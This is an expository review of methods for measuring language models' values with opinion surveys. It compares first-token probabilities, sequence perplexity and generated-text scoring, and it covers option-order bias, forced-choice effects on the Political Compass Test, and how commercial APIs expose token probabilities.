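# Single-option answers in survey-based evaluation of language model values

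## What a value survey of a language model records

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In a value survey, researchers give the model questions from an opinion poll or a psychological questionnaire, record an answer to each, and treat the answers as a description of the model's moral, political or cultural leanings. The method is cheap, and researchers can usually compare the model's answers with those of thousands of people who answered the same questions. Most such studies record one option or number per question, and many take it from a single response.

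Four instruments recur in this literature. The World Values Survey, which has run since 1981 and covers 120 countries, is the largest social survey in the world, according to King's College London's *What the world thinks about work* (2023). OpinionQA, the dataset behind *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), pairs multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. The Political Compass Test uses responses to 62 statements to place a respondent on an economic and a social axis (*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, 2025). The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire contains 57 one-line portraits of people, three for each of 19 values, and respondents rate how similar they are to each person on a six-point scale (*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, 2025).

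### From the question to a token

One item from the World Values Survey is the statement "Work should always come first, even if it means less spare time." In the 2017 American survey, 2,578 people answered it. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) gives the raw counts: 150 agreed strongly, 540 agreed, 686 neither agreed nor disagreed, 921 disagreed and 281 disagreed strongly. On a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly), the mean answer is 3.25.

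Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put the same item to four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each with seven to nine billion parameters. The prompt explained the scale and included the instruction "Say a number from 1 to 5 and nothing else."

The model receives this prompt as a sequence of tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. From the sequence it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. If token *i* has score *z*<sub>i</sub>, its probability is

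$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the researcher chooses. The result is the next-token distribution.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The tokens are possible actions of a customer-service program, but the arithmetic is the same if they are the digits 4, 3, 2 and 5 and all other tokens have negligible probability.

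| Temperature | "4" (disagree) | "3" (neutral) | "2" (agree) | "5" (disagree strongly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and a temperature above 1 flattens it. The ranking never changes.

A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is "4" at any temperature. Software usually treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 this model would answer "4" in about 64% of runs and "2" in about 14%.

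Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, after rescaling those probabilities. Libovický's sampling runs used *p* = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.7. Those settings, applied to the scores above, leave only "4", at 84%, and "3", at 16%. The model would never answer "agree", although that option had a 14% chance at temperature 1. So answers that a methods section describes as sampled may not follow the model's unmodified distribution.

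The decoder adds each token it picks to the context, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position. A one-digit answer takes one step. Chain-of-thought prompting adds many steps before the digit. Libovický's second version of the prompt required the model to give a step-by-step justification first and the number last. The probability of "4" then depends on the justification, and the overall chance of a 4 is an average over all the justifications the model might write, weighted by their probabilities. Libovický considers this format closer to real use, because people who chat with a model usually get responses longer than a digit.

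### Two reductions

A model's full response to a question about work and spare time is a distribution over texts, and many different texts express the same stance. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, who studied choices between two actions in moral dilemmas, define the probability of a choice as the total probability of all the texts that express it. The probability of one text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the ones before it. For a stance *a* and a prompt *x* this gives

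$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C(a)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{|s|} p(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

where *C(a)* is the set of texts that express *a*, and *s*<sub>t</sub> is the *t*-th token of text *s*. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses the same kind of sum to measure a model's uncertainty about meanings, as opposed to wordings.

Nobody can compute the sum in full. By Hydari and Iqbal's count, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> different texts of only 20 tokens, and the providers of many commercial models do not disclose token probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling responses, assigning each one to an action by a fixed rule, and calculating each action's share of the responses.

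Asking for "a number and nothing else" replaces this sum with the probability of a single label. A response that begins "I disagree" expresses disagreement but doesn't count toward the probability of the token "4", while one that begins with "4" counts even if it goes on to qualify or retract the answer. The instruction is also part of the prompt *x*, so the restricted and open questions have different response distributions from the first token onward.

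The most probable label can differ from the position a model takes in most of its full responses. Suppose that, without a strict format instruction, a model answers only "3" (neutral) with probability 0.35 and only "4" (disagree) with probability 0.30. The remaining responses begin with "I", and four in five of them go on to disagree while the rest are neutral. The total probability of disagreement is then 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58, but an evaluator who compared only the labels would record the model as neutral because "3" is the most probable label. Restricting answers to labels also removes reasons and conditions, such as a response that work comes first only in an emergency.

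The other reduction keeps only one answer from the distribution over the options, either the most probable option or a random draw. Greedy decoding gives the same answer for a model that puts 51% on "4" and a model that puts 99% on "4". With random sampling at temperature 1 and the probabilities in the table, two researchers who each sampled one answer from the same model and prompt would get different answers 53% of the time.

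A single-option answer omits both the model's reasoning and how often it would have answered differently, and recovering one does not recover the other. A researcher who samples a thousand digits can estimate the distribution over digits, but not what the model would have written in a paragraph. One long essay generated with greedy decoding includes the reasoning, but does not show how often other essays would have reached the opposite view.

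### From an answer to a claim about values

On its own, a recorded "4" shows only that the model gave this answer to this prompt under these settings. Published conclusions tend to be broader, and they come in two kinds that need different evidence.

One use of a value survey is to find which population a model resembles. This requires human answers and a measure of distance. Libovický rescales every answer to run from 0 to 1 and squares the gap between the model's answer and the human mean. On the work item, a 4 becomes 0.75 and the American mean becomes 0.56, so the squared gap is 0.035. The average of these squared gaps over 143 questions is the mean squared difference (MSD), the published measure of a model's distance from a country. The MSD between the American and British populations is 0.009, and between the German and Iranian populations it is 0.069.

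The second reduction directly affects this figure. An analyst who averaged many responses from the toy model at temperature 1 would get 3.53 instead of 4, and a squared gap of 0.005, a seventh of the value under greedy decoding. For a country with a mean of exactly 4, greedy decoding would instead understate the gap and show a perfect match.

The answer to one survey question can't identify a country. King's College London found that 10% of people in Japan agreed that work should always come first, compared with 28% in the United States, 82% in China and 92% in Egypt. An answer of "disagree" fits Japan better than Egypt, but it can't distinguish the United Kingdom, where 22% agreed, from Australia, where 21% did, so researchers combine several questions.

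The best-known example is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, in which Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) gave five OpenAI models the ten questions that underlie the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map places countries on two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular ones. Each prompt opened by telling the model that it was "an average human being" or something similar, and listed the permitted answers. For eight of the ten questions, the prompt also said "please do not give reasons". The researchers revised these instructions until the models reliably returned only an option. They ran each prompt once, at temperature 0, and averaged the map positions from ten wordings of the opening description (for GPT-3, they used only one). GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan. The paper concludes that all five models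 show values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

That broad result has held up better than the coordinates. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all landed in the self-expression half. For each model and question, the researchers added the spread of answers across ten random seeds to the spread across 30 rewordings of the prompt, and divided the total by the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 map units, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries. The ratio depends on which models are compared, and it measures how well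 the test distinguishes models from one another rather than from countries. Still, these measurements are too imprecise to support a claim that one model is "closest to Finland".

The other kind of claim is about the values a model will express in ordinary text, such as advice, summaries and draft emails. Tao and colleagues suggest that people who write with GPT's help may convey more interpersonal trust or more support for gender equity than they intended. But they caution that although people's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some real-world behavior, the same can't be assumed of a language model's answers. Libovický notes that a model might advocate a value when a prompt asks about it directly, yet produce other texts whose underlying values don't match. Stable answers would not rule out such a mismatch, since stability shows only that the test gives the same result when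 repeated. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) observe in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that real users do not typically ask survey questions.

### How earlier studies recorded answers

Libovický tabulated 25 studies from 2023 to 2025 that used surveys to evaluate the values of language models. Nine drew on the World Values Survey, alone or with another source. In 22 of the 25, the output was categorical, meaning one option from a fixed list or one score on a fixed scale. The three exceptions are Feng et al., Scherrer et al. and Benkler et al., though Scherrer et al. then sort each free response into one of two actions.

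The studies differ more in how they obtained the answer:

| Source of the answer | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the options, read from the model's logits | 5 |
| Greedy decoding | 3 |
| One sampled response | 7 |
| Several sampled responses (5 to 100) | 8 |
| The ten most probable tokens | 1 |
| Not specified | 1 |

Ten studies relied on greedy decoding or on one sampled response, and nine of them also recorded categorical output, so both reductions apply to those nine. These counts are a little uncertain because Libovický put a question mark beside the decoding method of seven studies, including three in the single-response group. Greedy decoding also does not always mean one answer per question. Tao and colleagues, who ran one of the three greedy studies, had ten answers per question for four of their five models, one for each wording. Those answers show how much the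 wording matters but not how responses to any one wording vary. Libovický's own experiment found that the choice of decoder changes the measured distance from human populations.

Fixed options are also common outside this table. Röttger and colleagues systematically reviewed work with the Political Compass Test and found that most studies forced the model to pick one of the listed answers. Researchers still apply survey questions to models much larger than those Libovický tested. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with those of 13 groups of World Values Survey respondents on 101 questions.

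Some recent studies sample more than one response per question. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models moral dilemmas in three question formats and two answer orders. They repeated each combination ten times at temperature 1, which produced 60 responses per dilemma from each model. The models replied in free text. The researchers used rules to match each reply to one of two actions, and a second language model to resolve replies that looked like refusals or invalid answers.

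## Choosing how to read the selected option

Researchers can read a model's selected option from the probabilities at the start of its reply, from the probability of each complete answer, or from the text it generates. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the three main methods in current use. They can produce three different answers for the same model and the same question.

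### Three scoring methods

First-token evaluation uses the model's raw scores at the position where its reply begins. The researcher keeps only the scores of the option labels, such as "A" to "D" or "1" to "5", and applies the softmax function to that short list:

$$p_{\text{token}}(o) = \frac{\exp(z_o)}{\sum_{o' \in O} \exp(z_{o'})}$$

Here *O* is the set of labels and *z*<sub>o</sub> is the score of label *o*. The denominator leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, so the results add up to one even if the labels had a combined probability of only 1% before rescaling. The method takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, chose it partly to save compute, since they needed answers for 2,420 demographic groups in 59 countries from every model they tested.

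Sequence perplexity scores the whole answer, for example "4. Disagree" instead of "4". The researcher supplies the text of each option and computes how probable the model finds its tokens, one after another. For an answer of *n* tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{ppl}(o) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})\right)$$

and the inverse of this number is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Dividing each inverse by the total gives a distribution over the options:

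$$p_{\text{seq}}(o) = \frac{\text{ppl}(o)^{-1}}{\sum_{o' \in O} \text{ppl}(o')^{-1}}$$

If every answer is one token long, the result is the same as in first-token evaluation. The method also works with models not trained to follow instructions, because they never have to produce an answer in the right format. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar method, which takes the likelihood of each World Values Survey answer text given the question and rescales the likelihoods to sum to one. On the importance of family, Google's PaLM-62b put most of its probability on "very important".

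Generated-option scoring lets the model write *N* replies and counts how many choose each option:

$$p_{\text{text}}(o) = \frac{n_o}{N}$$

Shen and colleagues drew ten replies per prompt at temperature 1 and searched each one for an option label in the required format. When a reply contained no valid option, they split its vote equally among all the options. Greedy decoding gives only one reply per prompt, so the chosen option gets the whole share.

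An invented example shows how much the methods' results can differ. Suppose the item about work and spare time offers only "2. Agree", "3. Neither agree nor disagree" and "4. Disagree". The model's reply begins with "Sure" with probability 0.75, "4" with probability 0.12, "3" with probability 0.10 and "2" with probability 0.03. Replies that begin with "Sure" go on to agree 72% of the time, disagree 20% of the time and choose the neutral option 8% of the time. For simplicity, assume that each label fully determines the words after it, and that the neutral answer has six tokens and the other two have three each.

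| Option | First-token evaluation | Sequence perplexity | Generated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (agree) | 12% | 21% | 57% |
| 3 (neutral) | 40% | 46% | 16% |
| 4 (disagree) | 48% | 33% | 27% |

First-token evaluation ignores "Sure" and records disagreement. Sequence perplexity records the neutral option, because averaging over its six tokens dilutes the uncertainty about the label more than averaging over three. But most of the replies the model would write agree with the statement.

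### Replies that do not begin with a label

Chat models often open with a pleasantry, and sometimes they decline to answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed in *My Answer is C* how unreliable this makes first-token evaluation. In one example, they asked a model how American colleges and universities compare with those of other developed nations, and told it to give only a single letter. The reply began with "Sure!" and only later named option C, "Above average". First-token evaluation compares the probabilities of the letters at the position where "Sure" appeared, so it scores replies that the model did not write.

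First-token evaluation can also record an answer when a model refuses to give one. When asked for its opinion of the European Union, one model replied that it had no personal opinions. One of the option letters still had a higher first-token probability than the others, so the method would record that letter as the model's answer. Wang and colleagues included "Refused" among the options to give the method a fair chance, but a model that declines in ordinary words may not put any probability on that option's letter.

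Their experiment covered 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA and six chat models: Llama2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral-7b-Instruct, and Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct. They presented every question in ten random option orders and used four versions of the instruction. The loosest asked the model to select one of the listed options. A stricter one added that it should give only a single letter, and the strictest told it to start its answer with a single letter. The fourth kept the loose wording and added an example of the format. The models generated all replies with greedy decoding. The mismatch rate was the share of cases in which the most probable label at the first token differed from the option in the written reply.

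The mismatch rate for the Llama2 models fell with size, from 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 13.3% for the 70-billion one. The Mistral models generally had lower rates. Stricter wording reduced the mismatch in every model except the newer Mistral-7b. Refusals explain a large part of the mismatch, since Llama2-7b-Chat refused up to 51.4% of the questions, but a considerable number of mismatches were unrelated to refusal.

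The example format also affected the answers. It showed a placeholder question with the line "Answer: C", and under this prompt first-token evaluation of Llama2-70b-Chat selected "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction. The written replies were spread more evenly over the options. When the researchers replaced "C" with "A/B/C", both the first-token answers and the written ones moved toward "A" and "B". An arithmetic example can teach the format with a correct answer, but an opinion question has no correct answer, so the letter in the example can act as a suggestion. Shen and colleagues chose an example with harmless content, a question about which animal lives in water, but its answer, "D. Fish", still shows one particular letter.

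Written replies also pose a measurement problem, because the evaluator has to match each one to an option. Wang and colleagues first tried string matching, which searches the reply for a pattern such as a capital letter followed by a period. It agreed with human annotation only 55% of the time on average, and 25% for Llama2-7b-Chat. They then labeled 2,070 replies by hand and fine-tuned a Mistral-7b model on part of them. This classifier reached 99% accuracy on replies it had not seen, and a version trained on only 80 examples reached at least 96%. An evaluator who relies on a simple text search may therefore blame the model for errors that the search introduced.

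These models date from 2023, and the size of their mismatch can't be assumed to hold for newer ones. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compares written and most probable ratings for generic statements, such as "birds fly". Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95–99% of items, depending on the question, while OLMo, an open model family, did so for as few as 58%. The mismatch differs widely between these newer models, so researchers have to measure it for each model.

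Some of the remaining disagreement has a technical cause that also affects survey scales. On a scale from 0 to 100, the most probable first token may not be the start of the most probable number. For example, 50 might be the most probable rating while "7" is the most probable first digit, because the small probabilities of the ratings from 70 to 79 add up. Ten-point scales have the same problem when a tokenizer splits "10" into two digits, because "1" and "10" then share a first token.

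A label can also have more than one token, since most tokenizers treat "A" with a space before it as different from "A" without one. Shen and colleagues found that some models, including Bloomz, put more weight on the version with the space, and that switching between the two sets of tokens could change the selected option in more than half of the questions. They counted both versions in their main experiments.

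### Option order and labels

Even a reply that begins with a valid label may reflect the layout of the question. A model can prefer an option because of its position in the list or the symbol attached to it, and both tendencies are called selection bias. Suppose a model has no stable response to a question and always picks "A". It will look strongly in favor if the list starts with "agree strongly" and strongly opposed if the list is reversed. Averaging over all orders removes this false opinion by giving every option the same share, but a model that splits its answers evenly under every order would produce the same average. Evaluators therefore need to report how much the answers change between orders alongside the average.

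Wang, Ma and colleagues measured that change as the entropy of the answers over their ten orders, which is zero if the model picks the same option every time and grows as the answers spread out. Under the loosest instruction, Llama2-7b-Chat's answers had an entropy of 1.19 with first-token evaluation and 0.41 with written replies. Written replies were at least as consistent in five of the six models. The exception was Mixtral, with an entropy of 0.52 for first-token evaluation and 0.68 for written replies.

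A follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested the same contrast on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. They introduced typos, swapped words, shuffled the options and added new ones. Shuffling the options had the largest effect:

| Model | Mismatch between first token and text | Entropy after shuffling, first token | Entropy after shuffling, text |
|---|---|---|---|
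| Mistral-7b | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama2-13b | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama2-7b | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-7b | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Written answers were clearly more stable than first-token answers in every model except Mistral-7b, where the two methods usually agreed. When Wang, Hu and colleagues added "Refuse", "I don't know" and "No correct answer" to the options, the first-token answer changed for up to nearly 70% of the questions in the Llama2 and Gemma models, while the written answer changed much less often. They also tried PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for each option label and removes it from the first-token probabilities. In the two models whose first-token and written answers disagreed on more than 50% of questions, written answers still showed less selection bias than the corrected probabilities. Llama2 opens with a space and Gemma tends to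 repeat "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading the probabilities one or two tokens later, but this helped only slightly.

MMLU questions have correct answers, so researchers can check the methods against those answers and not just against each other. Gemma-7b scored 50.8% when the researchers graded its text and 30.2% when they graded its first token, so the first token missed much of the knowledge that the model could express. But the reliance on correct answers also limits what the experiment implies for value surveys. A model that knows the answer to a psychology question should choose it regardless of the order of the options, but a question about whether work should come first has no correct answer to keep the model's choice stable.

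Refusals can also inflate the consistency scores. Llama2-7b-Chat refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios section, and its text answers there received a perfect score for selection bias because refusing every time counts as consistent. Its frequent refusals on OpinionQA probably also explain part of the low entropy of its written replies there.

### Stability on questions about values

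Shen and colleagues ran the comparison on 206 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, using instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They varied the prompt in ways that should not matter. One version gave only the instruction, the question and the options. Another began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", which pushes it to name a label next, and a third included the example about the fish. Separately, they reversed the order of the labels, so that "Very important" moved from "A" to "D", and replaced the letters with the digits 0 to 3.

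For each scoring method, they recorded how often the top option changed between two versions of a prompt. This is also called a mismatch rate, but the mismatch rates in *My Answer is C* compare two methods on the same prompt. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, which captures changes even when the top option stays the same, such as when its probability falls from 90% to 60%.

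None of the three methods was stable. With each, changing the prompt style often changed the selected option, and averaging over several prompt styles did not remove the effects of option order and labels. Larger models' answers changed less. Sequence perplexity varied least overall. When the prompt style changed, its top option changed less often than the other methods' in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral, and its distributions shifted less in every model. It was also the most stable when labels or option order changed. Text generation was more resistant to selection bias than first-token evaluation in the Llama and Qwen families, but neither was consistently more stable when the prompt style changed.

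Some of sequence perplexity's advantage may come from its formula. If two answers have four tokens each, and again only the label is uncertain, the geometric mean turns an 80% to 20% split between the labels into 59% to 41%, and a 60% to 40% split into 53% to 47%. A change of 20 percentage points in the label probabilities shrinks to six, which lowers the measured distance whether or not the model has become more stable. The rate at which the top option changes is less affected by this when the answers are equally long. When their lengths differ, a preference for the longer answer can also look like robustness, because changing the label in front of an answer doesn't change the length of its text.

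The conflict with the two Wang papers is also smaller than it looks. Both teams used greedy decoding, which gave one fixed reply per prompt, and a trained classifier, which made few extraction errors. Shen and colleagues sampled ten replies and searched them for labels. If a model favors one of two options by 55% to 45%, the less probable option still wins outright in about 26% of batches of ten. Counting sampled replies will therefore sometimes change the winner even when the prompt stays the same, while token probabilities contain no such noise. The Shen results show that counting ten replies, a realistic procedure, doesn't make a value score dependable, but they don't show that written answers are inherently as fragile as first-token answers.

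Stability is not enough, because a scoring rule that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly robust but uninformative, as Shen and colleagues point out. To test whether scores also respond to relevant information, they added a persona from one of six countries to the prompt and checked whether the answers moved toward that country's survey results. With one exception, the answers did so under all three methods. In most models, agreement with the survey results rose most under first-token evaluation, and in some, including Llama-3.1-70B, written answers hardly moved. The most stable method was therefore not the most responsive. Scores from all three methods correlated only weakly with how the models rated concrete actions.

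This is a reason for evaluations of values to report results from at least two scoring methods, with several prompt styles and with the options reversed. Reversing a five-point scale leaves the neutral option in third place, so researchers would miss a model's tendency to pick the middle position unless they also tried other orders.

### Predicting the answers of human respondents

Many researchers use the same techniques to predict how particular people would answer a survey, and they can judge those predictions against human data. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of obtaining an option, using 32 million simulated responses from ten open-weight model configurations. The models were given descriptions of real respondents and asked to predict votes in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, as well as answers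 to seven questions about social and cultural change from a 2021 Pew survey.

Each question appeared with full-text or indexed options, in the original or the reversed order. The table shows how well the answers agreed across these versions, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Method | How it produces an answer | 7–8 billion parameters | 32–70 billion parameters |
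|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Takes the option with the most probable first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First-token restricted | Does the same after limiting the vocabulary to the options | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Reads the probabilities after the words "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | Lets the model write only a valid option in a fixed template | 0.49 | 0.74 |
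| Restricted reasoning | Adds a written justification before that choice | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Verbalized distribution | Has the model write a probability for every option | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Open-ended classification | Has the model sort its own free reply into an option | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Open-ended distribution | Has the model turn its free reply into probabilities | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Restricted choice also predicted individual votes best. Ahnert and colleagues scored the predictions with a version of the F1 measure that runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common answers equally. Restricted choice scored higher than first-token probabilities by 0.148 on the American vote, 0.242 on the German vote of 2017 and 0.218 on that of 2025. They suggest that choosing an option in a template resembles the tasks on which developers train chat models, while these models' token probabilities match human answers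 poorly. They advise against the token-probability methods and recommend trying restricted generation first, since it also takes much less computation than long free replies.

The lead was much smaller on the Pew questions, which are the most similar to a value survey. Restricted choice gained only 0.015 there, which was not statistically significant, while writing a justification first gained 0.052 and classifying a free reply gained 0.037. The verbalized distribution came closest to the spread of human answers within groups, such as women or the residents of one state, on three of the four surveys. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion (2025)* uses the same technique because token probabilities tend to concentrate on a few answers far more than human opinion does.

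First-token evaluation can still be adequate for simulation if the researcher checks it. Jian and colleagues compared it with text-based methods in their own setting and found high consistency. The results of Ahnert and colleagues are a reason not to skip this check.

These experiments give good reasons to use categorical outputs when the aim is to simulate human respondents. The respondents also selected an option, so a model's predicted option can be compared directly with theirs, whereas an essay would have to be converted into an option before it could be scored. Researchers can also use the human answers to choose between methods, because a better method predicts more of them correctly.

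Neither reason applies to the values in a model's own text. When a prompt casts the model as a political scientist and describes a conservative Texan, the task is to use knowledge about that person. A model can predict the Texan's vote correctly and write something quite different when a user asks for advice on the same issue. Restricted generation also forces an answer where the model would otherwise have refused, as Llama2-7b-Chat did for half of the OpinionQA questions. A forced answer is useful for filling in a missing survey response, but misleading as a description of how the model behaves. Ahnert and colleagues exclude the evaluation of a model's own alignment from the scope of their results. That evaluation has to compare the selected options with text the model writes when no options are listed.

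### Token probabilities in commercial interfaces

Anyone can compute token probabilities for an open-weight model, but commercial providers return only some of them. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an option that returns the log probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of each token in a reply, along with the most probable alternatives. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove this option from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so researchers cannot obtain token probabilities from those two models. Terra's default reasoning effort is medium, so its available probabilities describe a different configuration from the one most developers start with.

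Restricting the answer format may also remove the probabilities. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that both models returned an empty list of probabilities when the request enforced JSON, but returned the probabilities when it didn't.

Google offers log probabilities through its Vertex AI platform and demonstrates them with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. The Google Cloud reference describes a list of top candidates at every step of the reply, and the documentation of LangChain, a software library, gives the list's length as 1 to 20. Google's newer Interactions interface appears to lack the feature, according to a developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

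Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log probabilities. According to the Chinese edition of its documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the interface also returns only one reply per request, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. A researcher who wants ten replies therefore has to send ten requests, and cannot use greedy decoding with those models.

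A list of 20 candidate tokens is often enough for first-token evaluation, but an option can be missing from it. Jian and colleagues gave missing options a capped share of the leftover probability. Sequence perplexity needs more than such a list, because the candidates at the second position depend on the first token the model generated. If the reply began with "4", the interface doesn't provide probabilities for the words that would have followed "2". A study that compares GPT-6 Astra with open-weight models therefore has to use generated text for all of them or score them by different methods.

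## Asking for free text and turning it into a score

A study that has to rely on generated text can also drop the list of options and let the model answer in its own words. The model can then give reasons, set conditions, argue both sides or decline to take a side. To compare these answers, researchers usually pass each one to a judge model, a second language model that reads the text and returns a label or score. The result depends on both models, so a gap between a survey score and a free-text score can come from the change of format or from the judge.

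### The Political Compass Test without its options

Röttger and colleagues removed the survey format from the Political Compass Test one step at a time. The test offers four answers to each of its 62 statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. By February 2024, 12 studies had given it to language models. Ten used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four answers. The other two let the model respond more freely and used a classifier to sort the responses into "agree" or "disagree". Only three of the 12 tested whether the result held when anything changed beyond repeating the same prompt. Eight did not report their generation settings, and six of those probably ran each prompt once at a temperature above zero, so their published positions may be based on one random response per statement.

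One of the ten forced-choice studies described its prompt as giving the model freedom to show its biases. Röttger and colleagues tested that idea by showing ten models the four options without telling them to choose one. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all at temperature 0. An answer was valid if it gave exactly one of the options. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the other GPT model gave one valid answer. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to between 6.5% and 45.2% of the statements, and the two Mistral models to 75.8% and 71.0%.

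Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid responses. Of these, 95 included a disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion. Even so, 63 responses presented arguments for both sides, 22 presented arguments for one, and only six were refusals to answer. Forcing a choice therefore replaced a discussion with a position that the model would not otherwise have taken, and Röttger and colleagues argue that such a position is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. However, a disclaimer can hide a leaning, as in the 22 one-sided responses. A forced choice might detect the same leaning in responses that look balanced, but it can't distinguish a hidden leaning from an arbitrary pick.

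The wording of the instruction also determined which models the test could score. The researchers tried four versions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of them, while GPT-3.5 gave at least 80.6%. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt added threats. One Mistral model always complied. These figures measure only how often the models gave valid answers, so they do not show how far the pressure moved a model on the political map.

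A separate experiment measured how far ten wordings of the opening question moved the two most compliant models on the map. Positions are given as an economic score, where negative is left, followed by a social score, where negative is libertarian. Mistral moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) when the prompt asked how it "perceives" each statement instead of asking for its "perspective". GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) after a similar change. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 map, but both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter. Across the ten wordings, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 to 23.

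The last experiment removed the answer options. Ten prompts described situations such as a debate, a podcast or a personal blog and asked the same two models for their opinion of each statement. The prompts still required the models to clearly agree or disagree. GPT-4 then labeled each response "agree", "disagree" or "neither". On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under most of the multiple-choice wordings but disagreed under most of the open-ended ones. Mistral did so on 23. No statement moved from disagreement to agreement.

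The answers that changed mostly moved right on the economic axis (66.6% for GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for Mistral) and toward the libertarian side on the social axis (84.6% and 69.2%). Every reversal ran from "agree" to "disagree", so the shift may simply reflect a tendency to accept statements when choosing from a list, or to reject them when writing an opinion piece, rather than more right-wing libertarian views. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, later reconstructed the test's scoring formula and found that agreement moves the score in one direction on 31 of the 43 social statements and in the other on 12. A model could therefore appear to have changed its politics just by disagreeing more often.

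Free text did not remove the effect of wording either. Mistral agreed with 10 statements in one situation and disagreed with them in another, and GPT-3.5 did so with 13. Those counts are lower than the 14 and 23 under multiple choice, but a general tendency to disagree would also make answers look more stable. The models date from 2023, so the percentages describe older systems. The experiment still separates three things that a forced choice combines: whether a model takes a side, which side it takes, and how it responds to pressure.

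### Writing first and choosing second

Researchers can score free text without a separate judge by asking the model that wrote the answer which option matches it. Debevc and colleagues compared this procedure with direct choice on the same 62 statements. They used four Gemma 3 models from Google and four Qwen 3 models from Alibaba, all open-weight, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

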